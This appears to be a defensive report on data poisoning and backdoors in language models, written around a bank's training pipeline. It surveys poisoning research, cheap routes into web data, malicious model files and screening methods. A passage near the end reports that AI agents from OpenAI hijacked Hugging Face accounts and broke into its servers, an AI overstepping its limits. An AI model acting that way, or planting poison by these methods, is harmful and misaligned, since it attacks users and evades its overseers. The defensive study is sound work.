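Suppose the bank's fraud model also learns how much extra trust to give each merchant. It gives a fraction *k*/(*k* + *g* + 50) of the maximum, where *k* is the number of poisoned payments to that merchant and *g* is the number of genuine ones. The 50 keeps the extra trust small when there are few payments. If an attacker uses a merchant that appears nowhere else in the data, 450 poisoned payments give that merchant 450/500, or 90%, of the maximum. Adding ten million payments to other merchants wouldn't change this, because the formula counts only payments to that merchant. But if the merchant also had 1,000 genuine payments, the same 450 poisoned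 payments would give it only 450/1,500, or 30%.

A rare trigger is like the otherwise unused merchant. Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so clean data does little to correct what the model has learned about it. A false claim about a familiar subject is more like the busy merchant, because accurate articles on the subject counteract the claim. The poisoned share of the training data could therefore matter more for misinformation than for backdoors.

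This toy model leaves out much of how language models learn. Souly and colleagues suggest that their result may also arise because larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the extra clean data.

### Harder behaviours need more poison

Experiments published in 2026 also suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters, but they show that 250 is not a general rule. For *SilentCall* (2026), researchers tested a backdoor that makes an AI agent secretly call a software tool. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data. It often took hold with about 1,000 or more. Near the boundary, the outcome depended on the random seed, and the training loss, the measure of error that developers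 usually watch, gave no warning.

The number of poisoned samples again mattered more than their share of the training data, but this backdoor needed roughly ten times as many as the one that made GPT-3.5 answer in German. Clean data also helped to hide the backdoor, because when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model tended to misbehave even without the trigger, which made the attack easy to notice.

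The need for more poison is even clearer in pretraining. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made an agent run a harmful command on its user's computer. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then trained the models into agents with clean data. The success rate was zero in all five runs with 250 poisoned documents.

Their documents were much shorter than those of Souly and colleagues, at about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained only about 50,000 tokens. Runs with 2,500 documents are a fairer comparison because they contained roughly as much poisoned text as the 2025 experiment. Even in those runs, the finished agents produced the command on at most 1.4% of test prompts, with 32 tries at each prompt.

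The backdoor was much stronger when poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, or roughly half a million documents. When the trigger was ordinary text that a user might type without the attacker's help, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command in 50.9% of individual tries, and at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts. A rare string that the attacker had to supply worked on only 10.5% of prompts.

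These results show that a backdoor from pretraining can survive ordinary clean training afterwards, which the 2025 study did not establish. They don't settle whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters for this behaviour. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, the success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% for the small, medium and large models. Each figure comes from a single run, and when Hu and colleagues repeated the large model's training at 0.1% poison, the success rate ranged from 3.8% to 20%.

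Clean data can even make an attack stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to plant a backdoor that made it answer in German when a prompt contained a trigger, but it never did. When they added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts with the trigger. Among datasets of 30,000 examples, the backdoor was strongest when 30% of the examples were poisoned and absent when all of them were.

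According to the researchers, the trigger and the task always appear together in the poisoned examples, so the training algorithm can't tell which one causes the behaviour and tends to link it to the task. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger rule out the task as the cause, which leaves the trigger as the best explanation. The attack still needs a minimum number of poisoned samples, however much clean data the firm adds.

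If the bank tests a contractor's 500 examples by fine-tuning a trial model on them alone, a harmless result wouldn't show, on this evidence, that the examples are safe to mix with the other 39,500.

### Getting poison into public data

The supplier's pretraining data is the hardest route to assess, because the bank can't inspect it and there are so many possible attackers. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines whether an outsider could insert chosen material into such datasets. The researchers priced the lapsed domains in ten large image datasets that are distributed as lists of web addresses. By buying $60 worth of these domains, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets.

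In one of them, LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. The researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy and trained a model on it. The model gave a targeted image the wrong label 60% of the time. They also estimated that copies of Wikipedia made before editors could undo malicious changes might preserve them in 6.5% of its English articles. That estimate ignores bans and limits on editing, so a real attacker would probably manage much less.

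The researchers contacted the publishers, who then added hashes to six of the datasets so that users can check whether an image is still the original. But three large datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes. The 250-document result also means that an attacker may need to poison far less than 0.01% of a dataset, at least for a simple backdoor.

More recent work considers a route that needs no purchase. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text in a public comment section would end up in training data. They multiplied three figures:

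| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| A crawled web page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page passes the developer's filters | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

An attacker who posted only on pages with comments would need about 6,300 attempts to get 250 poisoned pages into the data, because about 4% of comments on those pages would get through. At the 0.13% rate, it would take about 190,000 attempts, but that rate is a share of all crawled pages, most of which have no comments.

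However, the test comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens. At that length, 250 comments contain about 3% as much text as the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used, and there is no evidence that so little text would be enough. Graf and colleagues simulated the comments instead of posting them on real websites, and tested the filters of one openly documented dataset. A commercial developer's filters may be stricter.

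They then tested this kind of text on small models by trying to make them favour one brand over its rival. With 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion parameters favoured the chosen brand in 71.5% of tests, up from 52.5%. After ordinary fine-tuning, the gap between the poisoned and clean models shrank to less than three percentage points. Larger models kept less of the bias after fine-tuning, whereas Hu and colleagues' backdoors grew stronger as models got larger. This may be because ordinary text mentions both brands but hardly ever contains a backdoor's trigger. Whatever the reason, a bank can't assume that a larger model is either safer or more vulnerable.

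### False medical facts

In the best-known test of planted misinformation, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a popular training dataset, with false medical claims (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*). Models trained on the altered data were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they scored as well as clean models on the usual medical benchmarks.

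Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that one million false tokens about vaccines out of 100 billion training tokens, contained in about 2,000 articles, increased harmful content by 4.8%. According to a review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, this increase was in response to adversarial prompts, which testers write to draw out bad answers, so the rise for ordinary patients' questions could be smaller.

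The researchers also estimated, in a passage quoted by TechSpot, that a similar attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would need 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. They kept the poisoned share at 0.001%, so 20 times as much data required 20 times as many articles. That may be reasonable for vaccines, because accurate articles about them are plentiful. For an obscure drug that few pages mention, the number of articles needed might hardly grow. The $100 pays only for generating the articles. The attacker would still have to get them past the filters, and Graf and colleagues' estimate suggests this is the harder part.

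Alber and colleagues propose checking a model's answers against a database of established medical relationships. In their tests this caught 91.9% of harmful content, although about one in five of the passages it flagged were harmless. A bank could do something similar for fees and interest rates, where it knows the right answers, but this would be much harder for general advice.

### How often it happens

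These experiments show what an attacker could do. There is little evidence that anyone has poisoned a commercial language model, partly because people often treat an attempt, or a chatbot's use of a bad web page, as proof of poisoning.

Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a false article about being the best hot-dog eater in technology journalism. In less than 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. They probably found the article through a live web search, though the blog presents this as poisoned training data. A developer is very unlikely to have collected the page, retrained a model and released it within a day. Deleting the page should largely fix the weakness in web search, whereas a model that had learned the claim would need further training.

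The same doubt applies to the Pravda network, whose pages chatbots have cited. A better test would be to turn off web search and ask two versions of a model the same questions, one trained before the network published its claims and one after. If only the newer version repeated the claims, that would be good evidence that they had entered its training data.

Poison Fountain, a protest project that began in January 2026, asks website owners to serve flawed material to the crawlers that gather training data. The number of participating websites measures how much poison the protesters offer, but the poison's effect depends on how much survives filtering and whether models trained on it behave differently.

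Security vendors report much higher rates in their surveys. IO, which sells compliance software, reported in 2025 that about a quarter of the British and American firms it surveyed had suffered data poisoning in the past year. This is hard to believe, since a backdoor is difficult to detect even in a laboratory. Suppose 1% of firms had really been attacked and said so, and a quarter of the rest answered yes because they had found wrong labels or suffered a prompt injection. The survey would then show a rate of about 26%, and it would still miss any firm that had been poisoned without noticing. IO's figure is better evidence that managers are worried than of how many firms have corrupted models.

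Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets more carefully, looking for web domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. In the smaller dataset, for which they had the original images, they found one suspicious domain, which belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. In the larger one, they checked a sample of the changed domains and found no sign of an attack. Their search could detect only this method of poisoning, and only in those datasets.

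| Case | Did someone try to influence a model? | Did a trained model change? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Tay | Yes | Yes |
| Ransomware samples sent to VirusTotal | Yes | The family was misclassified |
| Spam campaign against Gmail | Yes | Not established |
| Pravda network | Reportedly | Not established |
| False hot-dog article | Yes, as a demonstration | Probably not |
| Poison Fountain | Yes | Not established |
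| Vendor survey | Firms say so | Not established |

Tay and the VirusTotal case are most relevant to the bank if it plans to retrain its support model on new chats every week, because those systems also kept learning from data the public submitted.

### Ranking the bank's routes

There are too few confirmed cases for the bank to reliably estimate the "chance per year" in its risk register. It can still compare the number of poisoned samples each person could place in the training data with the number needed in the fine-tuning experiments, which was 50 to 90 for a simple behaviour and about 1,000 for a hidden action. These figures are rough guides, since a different model or learning rate could make them several times larger or smaller.

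| Rank | Route | Reach | Worst plausible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Folder holding the dataset | 40,000 samples, far more than either experiment needed | Sends customers who report a stolen card to a fraudster's phone number |
| 2 | One contractor | 500, enough for a simple backdoor | The same, if the model learns it as easily as switching language |
| 3 | Supplier's pretraining data | Unknown | A backdoor shared by every firm that uses the model |
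| 4 | Customers | 150, but only the questions | Strange replies to unusual phrases |
| 5 | One website | 20 | Wrong facts about a product |

The supplier's data ranks third because the bank can't put a number on it, and because someone who poisons the public web is less likely to be targeting this bank. Another firm could reasonably rank it higher. If its support model could cancel cards or move money, for example, the results of Hu and colleagues would be a reason to do so.

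Small changes in how the bank works can reorder the list. If a supervisor at the contracting company can edit all 6,000 examples, the supervisor's account belongs near the top. If the bank starts training on the model's own replies whenever customers rate them as helpful, customers can influence the answers as well as the questions, and 150 samples could then be enough for a simple backdoor.

Websites would also move up if the support model searched the web before it answered, because a single page could then mislead it without the model being trained on it. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* warns that instructions hidden in the documents such systems read are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data. The bank would need to add the search tool to its drawing and note that one page may be enough there.

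## Controlling where data and models come from

The bank ranked the folder that holds the finished dataset as the most dangerous route into its support model, because seven accounts can change everything in it. The bank now has to decide which sources to include in that folder and make sure it trains only on the data it approved.

Much of the official advice on sourcing data and models comes from joint guidance on AI data security, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published in May 2025 with the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies in the US, Britain and New Zealand. In October, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) released a companion guide on AI supply chains, which it updated in March 2026 with the backing of agencies in seven other countries. Both documents recommend good practices, but neither includes measurements of how much poisoning those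 practices prevent.

### From choosing a source to training on it

The cheapest protection is to stop using a data source. The 4,000 web pages supply a tenth of the bank's examples but expose it to 200 website owners it doesn't know. If its own product documents cover the same topics, it can leave the pages out. In the May 2025 guidance, the agencies advise firms not to use web-crawled data they can't properly check.

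If the bank keeps some public pages, it should avoid any that changed in the last few days. Carlini and colleagues estimated that holding back a copy of Wikipedia for a day, instead of five minutes, would raise the share of malicious edits that editors reverse in time from 50% to 90%. But that share includes only edits that somebody eventually reversed, so a false claim that nobody noticed would get through however long the bank waited.

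The bank records the source, date, author and any later changes for each example it keeps. An entry might read "written by contractor 7 on May 4, shortened by a bank employee on May 9". This record doesn't make the example safe, but if contractor 7's account turns out to be stolen, the bank can find the other 499 examples that came from it.

The bank then freezes a version of the dataset and computes a hash for each of the 40,000 examples. With SHA-256, a common method, each hash is 32 bytes, so the whole list is about 1.3 megabytes. A single hash for the entire dataset would also reveal a change, but not which example had changed.

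An intruder who can edit the folder may also be able to edit the list of hashes to match. A manager therefore signs the list. According to *Sentry* (2025), signing software computes a short hash of the content and signs that hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. None of the seven accounts that can write to the folder should have access to the secret key.

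Every later correction becomes a new entry in a log that staff can add to but not erase. The agencies recommend that whoever makes a change also sign it.

Just before training, the software checks the signature and recomputes the hashes. If the check fails, the agencies advise stopping the run and auditing the whole database. The check should come after the last script that processes the data. If the bank checks the files and then runs a script that reformats them, an intruder who has altered the script can still poison the data.

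The bank can test this by changing one example in a trial copy and confirming that training stops. It should also count how often staff override the check. If a job that tidies spacing changes 400 hashes a week, staff will soon approve mismatches without looking, and 100 poisoned examples could get through.

In their May 2025 guidance, the agencies suggest adding clean data to outnumber poisoned samples, so that the model "forgets" them. This may well work against inaccurate information, which is the subject of that passage, but it now looks doubtful as a general defence. Souly and colleagues' later experiments suggest it would do little against a backdoor with a rare trigger, and Clarke and colleagues found a case in which clean data made the backdoor stronger.

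### What each check can prove

Suppose an attacker wants the support model to give a fraudster's phone number to customers who report a stolen card. Whether the bank's checks expose the attack depends on when and where the attacker inserts the false number.

| What the attacker does | What the bank's checks show |
|---|---|
| Changes a web page after the bank approved it | If the bank downloads the page again, the hash no longer matches |
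| Puts the number on the page before the bank approves it | Nothing, because the hash matches the false page |
| Edits examples in the folder | The hashes no longer match the signed list |
| Edits the examples and the list of hashes | The signature fails |
| Signs altered data with the manager's stolen key | The signature is valid, but the log may show an approval the manager doesn't remember |
| Writes the examples as a contractor | Nothing at first, but the provenance record later shows which examples to remove |

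A matching hash shows that data has not changed since someone computed the hash, and a valid signature shows whose key signed it. Neither shows that the data was clean when it was hashed or signed, or that the signer was honest.

Hashes also protect only what they cover, and only if somebody checks them. Carlini and colleagues found that LAION-5B, a large image collection, had published hashes of each image's web address and caption, which would still match if someone replaced the image. Two face datasets did include image hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

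Strict checking can discard much of a dataset when the data is hosted on other people's websites. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A firm that discarded every mismatch would have lost 62% of the available images. Most of the mismatches presumably arose because websites had resized or re-encoded the images. A looser fingerprint that ignores small changes would keep more images, but attackers can design a poisoned image to match it. The bank has only 4,000 pages, so it can avoid the problem by keeping its own copies, provided it has the right to.

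### Labelling companies and data vendors

Several AI suppliers had serious breaches in 2026. The one closest to the bank's situation was at Mercor, which hires experts to produce training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. According to Biometric Update's *AI company's breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*, Mercor traced the breach to malicious code inserted into LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data, and the intruders may have had access to clients' datasets. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI to Do Human Jobs* reports that contractors filed five lawsuits.

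Meta paused its work with Mercor after a breach. Social Media Today's *Meta pauses all contracts with Mercor after breach* suggests that the breach could have compromised the integrity of the data, but the published accounts describe theft and give no evidence that anyone altered a dataset. Futurism thinks clients were mainly worried that rivals would learn how they train their models. A client that also worried about poisoning would have needed to know whether the stolen credentials allowed changes to its files.

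Even official documents contain little evidence of actual poisoning through suppliers. The supply-chain guidance states that earlier joint reporting "confirmed" that attackers are already poisoning training data. If this refers to the May 2025 guidance, that document describes methods and costs but no actual case.

The bank can still prepare in case its labelling company has a breach like Mercor's. In the supply-chain guidance, the agencies recommend contract terms such as audit rights and a clear division of responsibilities, and advise customers to make sure suppliers report incidents when they discover them. The table applies this advice to poisoning.

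| What to ask the supplier | What to put in the contract |
|---|---|
| Who can change our data, including at subcontractors? | Individual accounts with a second login factor, and the bank's approval for new subcontractors |
| Can you trace each example to one worker? | A fixed pseudonym on every example, with the supplier keeping the real names |
| How would you notice a change to finished work? | Signed deliveries, and change logs kept for as long as the bank uses the model |
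| What do you tell customers after a breach? | Notice within 24 hours that covers data the intruder could have changed, as well as data copied |
| Can we check your answers? | The right to trace 50 random examples a year back to the worker who submitted them |
| Who pays if we have to retrain? | A liability limit based on the bank's likely loss |

The last row needs attention because suppliers often limit their liability to the fees they charge. If the bank paid €30,000 for labels and a poisoned fraud model cost it €500,000, it could recover at most 6% of the loss from the supplier under such a limit.

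The agencies also suggest that buyers ask for a formal certificate that the data contains no *known* compromised material. A supplier could truthfully sign this for a poisoned dataset if nobody had noticed the poison. The bank would learn more from a signed statement of who had access to the data, which checks the supplier ran and the results.

### Splitting the work

Dividing the work between suppliers only partly limits what any one of them can do. If the bank replaced its labelling company with three that wrote 2,000 examples each, an intruder at one would still control more than enough examples for a simple backdoor. The main benefit is that, after discovering the attack, the bank could remove that company's examples and lose only 5% of its dataset.

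How the bank assigns topics matters more. Suppose 300 of the contractors' examples concern stolen cards. If one contractor writes them all, that person controls everything the contractors teach the model about stolen cards. If the bank assigns questions at random among 12 contractors, a dishonest contractor writes only about 25 of the 300, and the other 275 or so give the right phone number. Random assignment helps prevent a false answer to a common question, but it is less effective against a rare trigger, which a contractor could put in all 500 of their examples, whatever the topic.

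For simple labels such as "fraud" and "legitimate", two people can label each payment independently and a bank employee can settle disagreements. A dishonest labeller would then need an accomplice to mislabel a payment without causing a disagreement. With 12 labellers paired at random for each payment, two accomplices would share one payment in 66 on average, so they could mislabel about 91 of 6,000 this way. Labelling every payment twice doubles the cost of labelling, but the bank could limit the second label to large payments.

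Double labelling does not stop an intruder who changes the finished file, because both labels are in the same company's system. To guard against that, the bank needs a different company to provide the second label.

Synthetic data, which a vendor generates with an AI model, is harder to split among independent sources. Three vendors may all use the same model, and a bias or backdoor in it could reach all three datasets. The bank should ask each vendor for the model's name and version, the prompts it used, how it filtered the results, and who could change any of these. If the vendors used the same model, the bank should count them as one source. In the supply-chain guidance, the agencies advise giving real data more weight than synthetic data, though their reason is bias, not poisoning.

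### Malicious code in model files

Firms that download a model usually get it from a public repository, most often Hugging Face, where anyone can upload models and datasets. The download can contain malicious code that runs when someone loads the file or starts an accompanying script. This code can steal passwords from the computer even if nobody asks the model a question. A learned backdoor, by contrast, consists only of ordinary-looking parameters and does nothing until someone uses the model.

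In May 2026 someone uploaded a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model to Hugging Face under a similar name. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the page copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and included a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows machines. It was among the site's top trending repositories, with more than 200,000 downloads, although HiddenLayer initially judged that number to be inflated. The attack did not require changing what a model had learned. A user could have avoided it by following the link from OpenAI's website instead of searching for the name.

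Many model files use pickle, a Python format that can store instructions along with numbers. Scanners read these instructions to look for malicious code. *SafePickle* (2026) tested existing scanners on 727 pickle files from Hugging Face. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of malicious files caught with the share of alarms that are correct, ranged from 7% to 63%. A scanner that caught half the malicious files and was right in five out of six alarms would score about 63%.

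The researchers' own method scored 90% on those files but 81% on a separate collection. The lower score is a better guide to how the method would do on new files. A simpler solution is to refuse pickle files and accept only formats that cannot contain instructions. The agencies say such formats rarely have significant downsides.

A better scanner or a safer file format would not reveal a learned backdoor, because the backdoor contains no code to detect. Finding the backdoor requires testing the model's behaviour or internal activity. Reports about "malicious models" often blur the distinction between learned backdoors and malicious code. For example, *Models Are Codes* (2024) uses the term "malicious code poisoning" for code hidden in model files.

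The counts can also mislead because they measure how much dangerous code people upload and are almost no guide to how many models have learned from poisoned data. ReversingLabs, a security company, found two models with malicious code that Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* notes signs that researchers had uploaded some similar models, though the files could still give an outsider control of the user's machine.

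Datasets can also carry code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's own servers, and that the intruders then stole credentials and reached several internal systems. Fortune (2026) reports that the intruders were AI models from OpenAI. The bank should therefore open outside data on an isolated machine first, as the agencies also recommend.

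Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models or datasets. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that this doesn't establish that the intruder was unable to change files. A firm that had recorded its own file hashes before July could compare them with the files on the site instead of relying on Hugging Face's investigation.

### What a signed model leaves open

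Signatures can show that a downloaded model comes from its developer. In the OpenSSF Model Signing specification, an industry format, the signature covers the hashes of all the files in a model's folder. Nvidia signs the models in its catalogue this way, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that checking the signature on download is still a manual step. Firms that don't set up this check get no protection from the signature.

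The signature should cover the whole release, but developers often sign only a language model's parameters and leave out the templates and settings that determine how the software presents a user's text to the model. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that alters the unsigned templates while the signed parameters stay the same. Signing everything and checking the signature each time the model runs prevents this attack.

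A publisher's account on a repository is weaker evidence of a model's origin than a signature, because anyone who controls the account can publish under its owner's name. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before major hack* reports that OpenAI's agents hijacked two Hugging Face user accounts in May. There is no sign that the agents used the accounts to upload altered models.

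Many firms run a quantised copy of a model instead of the file the developer signed. A quantised copy stores the parameters less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Whoever makes the copy is usually not the developer, and could alter the model in the process. Signing the copy would show who made it, but not that it is faithful to the original.

To check that, an outsider has to repeat the compression and get exactly the same file. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of quantised models on Hugging Face, and none recorded enough detail for this. When they tried to reproduce files from four repositories using only the published details, none of the files in one popular format matched. After they supplied two missing settings, seven of the eight files they tested matched exactly.

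The problem, at least in those four repositories, was poor record-keeping, not tampering. The bank can avoid it by downloading the signed original model and compressing it in-house. But if the developer's original contains a backdoor, a faithful copy may contain it too.

A bill of materials lists the components of a model, such as its base model, datasets and software libraries. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that neither this list nor a signature shows which site distributed the model. The list is most useful when someone reports that a particular dataset was poisoned, because a firm can then search its lists for that dataset in minutes instead of writing to every supplier. This works only if the suppliers listed their datasets by version, and it won't reveal a problem that nobody has reported.

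### Buying access to a model

A firm that uses a provider's model over the internet doesn't have the model file, so it can't hash or scan it and has to rely on what the provider will show. In the supply-chain guidance, the agencies suggest asking how a vendor ensures that nobody has tampered with its training data. A vendor can answer such a broad question with general assurances, so the firm should ask for specific evidence.

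| What to ask the provider | Evidence worth having |
|---|---|
| Which model answers our requests? | A fixed version name, and notice before it changes |
| What did it learn from, and how did you filter that data? | The kinds of sources used, and test results for the filters |
| If you didn't train it, who did? | The original's name, version and hash, and a record of any changes |
| Who can alter the model after training? | An outside auditor's report on access to the model files |
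| How do you protect data we upload for fine-tuning? | A hash of the uploaded file, which the provider checks again before training |
| Have you looked for hidden behaviour? | The test method, the results and what the test could miss |

Some providers can offer stronger evidence than a document. Liu and Tsai mention hardware that signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs. This could help show that the provider is running the version it named, but it would not show that the version is free of backdoors.

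The firm also needs to know what an attacker could reach by breaking into the provider. On October 6, 2026, Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, discovered that someone was using its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes what three customers reported. At Uber, the attacker used the provider's valid credentials to read driver's licence data without setting off an alert. Notion said the exposed data included transcripts of chats with its AI.

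The third customer, the coding company Cursor, had given Fireworks a key that opened a store of records from its coding agents. The records contained other credentials, which led to a tampered software extension in Cursor's marketplace. Copying data can therefore give an attacker the access needed to alter it. If the records had included a password for a training dataset, the attacker could have used it to poison a model.

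David advises customers to limit what each key can access and where someone can use it from, send the provider as little data as possible, and practise cutting the provider off quickly. The bank could practise by cancelling the provider's keys one morning and seeing whether staff can answer customers without the model.

A small bank has little power to negotiate with a large AI company and may get only standard documents, but it can still compare providers by what those documents contain. If a provider won't say where its model came from or who can change it, the bank could let the model draft replies for staff to check, but not cancel cards or move money.

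## Screening training data for poison

Hashes and signatures can't detect poisoned examples that a contractor writes before the bank signs its dataset, so the bank has to examine the content of the data. Screening software gives each training sample a suspicion score, and the bank deletes or inspects the samples above a threshold. Every such filter relies on an assumption about how poison differs from clean data, so it misses poison that doesn't differ in that way.

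### Counting copies and words

The filters that take the least computing power detect repetition, because an attacker who needs hundreds of poisoned samples may reuse text. A duplicate check finds exact copies by comparing hashes, and near copies by measuring how many short runs of words two documents share.

How well screening for duplicate text works depends on whether the attacker reuses text. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that Common Crawl, a public web archive from which developers build training sets, contained output from tools that website owners use to sabotage AI crawlers. One home-made tool served the same pages under many addresses, so 179 captured pages contained only 55 distinct documents. Poison Fountain, a protest project, generates new text for every request, and its 14 captured pages were all different.

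A word-frequency check compares how often each word appears in the new data and in a trusted reference set. Suppose 90 of the bank's 40,000 new examples contain a trigger word that appeared once in last year's 40,000. This 90-fold increase stands out, and an employee can read all 90 examples in an afternoon. But the name of a card the bank launched in spring would stand out just as much, so someone has to read the flagged examples before deleting any.

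Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that a word-frequency check caught every sample of a well-known backdoor, with no false alarms. That backdoor's trigger was an invented word, but if a trigger is a common phrase or a topic, there may be no unusual word to count.

### Looking for outliers

Outlier detection measures how far each sample lies from the rest. For text, a common measure is perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts the text. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) points out that such filters rely on poison lying far from clean data, and that attackers can break them by designing poison that lies close to it. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) broke several common outlier filters this way in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. With 3% poisoned data, they raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24%.

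Poisoned data can look more ordinary than clean data. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), the poisoned examples had lower median perplexity than the clean ones in all three datasets tested (21 against 25, 59 against 233, and 35 against 92). A filter that flagged high perplexity, with false alarms limited to 5%, caught 2.8% of the poison in one dataset and none in the other two. Flagging low perplexity, meaning unusually predictable text, would have worked much better on those two datasets, but a defender wouldn't know in advance whether to flag high or low values.

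Developers of large pretraining sets also run quality filters designed to remove junk. Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's output through four public sets of these filters. The set for code kept 93.6% of the poisoned code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, even though two-thirds of the poisoned files contained errors such as broken logic or misused functions.

The filters for text were stricter, but they rejected text because of its format rather than because it was poisoned. The filters used to build FineWeb, a public training set, kept 13% of Poison Fountain's text and only 0.3% of genuine technical documentation in a similar format. The researchers also searched 443 million FineWeb documents for pages from another sabotage tool and found one. They did not train any models on the material, so its effect is unknown.

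### Clustering a model's internal representations

If the text looks normal, a firm can instead examine how a model processes it. Each layer of a neural network turns an input into a list of numbers, called its internal representation. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, use these numbers as follows:

1. Train a model on the suspect data.
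2. Record the representation of each training sample in the last hidden layer, just before the output.
3. Take the samples with one label and compress each representation to about ten numbers.
4. Split those samples into two clusters.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

The method assumes that the model gives clean and poisoned samples the same label for different reasons. A fraud model might label most payments legitimate because the amount and payee are normal, but label the poisoned ones legitimate because they contain the trigger. The model's representations of clean and poisoned samples should then fall into separate groups.

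Step 5 is the difficult one, because the clustering always produces two groups, even from clean data. One clue is the size of the smaller group. When 15% of a class was poisoned, the smaller group usually held 15% of the class, whereas in clean classes it held at least 30%. A more reliable test is to retrain the model without the suspect group and see how the new model labels it. If the new model labels a group of supposedly negative film reviews as positive, the original labels are probably false.

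Chen and colleagues used clustering to separate poison from clean data almost perfectly in tests on handwritten digits, road signs and film reviews. However, poison made up at least 10% of the attacked class in these tests. When poison is much rarer, the two clusters may reflect natural variation in the clean data instead. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) adds that clustering separates poison from clean data poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel.

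Clustering can also discard a lot of good data. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer clustering filters on four question-and-answer datasets that contained no poison. On average, one kept 73% of the examples and the other 79%, so a firm with clean data would have lost more than a fifth of it.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also start from a model's internal representations, but they score each sample instead of forming clusters. Within each class, they find the direction in which the representations vary most. The score of sample *i* is its squared projection on that direction:

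*s*ᵢ = ((*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) · *v*)²

Here *r*ᵢ is the sample's representation, *r̄* is the class average, and *v* is the unit vector along which the representations vary most. The firm deletes the highest-scoring samples and retrains the model from scratch. The method assumes that poisoned samples are common enough, and different enough from clean ones, to determine *v*.

Suppose a model represents each payment with two numbers. Among clean payments, both numbers average 0, and their variances are 1 and 4. Ten of 100 payments are poisoned, all at (10, 0). They raise the variance of the first number to about 10, well above that of the second, so *v* points along the first. The first number's average rises to 1, so each poisoned payment scores (10 − 1)² = 81, while clean ones score about 2 on average.

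If only one of the 100 payments is poisoned, the variance of the first number is about 2. That is less than 4, so *v* points along the second number and the poisoned payment scores 0, the lowest score possible. The payment is as far from the clean ones as before, but one poisoned payment is too few to change the leading direction.

Tran and colleagues prove that their method can separate the two groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group. The distance has to be about 8σ at 10% poison and about 155σ at 0.025%. The constant is loose, and the ten poisoned payments above are easy to find at a shorter distance than this. But rarer poison does have to stand out more, as the formula implies.

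The researchers added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. Deleting the highest-scoring images removed all or nearly all of the poison in most runs. In the worst run shown, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, but the backdoor's success rate still fell from 74% to 2% after retraining. The method did much worse in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), where the poisoned images closely resembled the class they joined. In that study, the researchers ran the filter on only the poisoned class and let it flag 135 images, enough to include all 100 poisoned ones. In most tests it found none of them.

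The firm also has to guess how many images in each class are poisoned, because the method deletes 1.5 times that number from every class. With ten classes and a guess of 250 per class, it deletes 3,750 images, even if none are poisoned.

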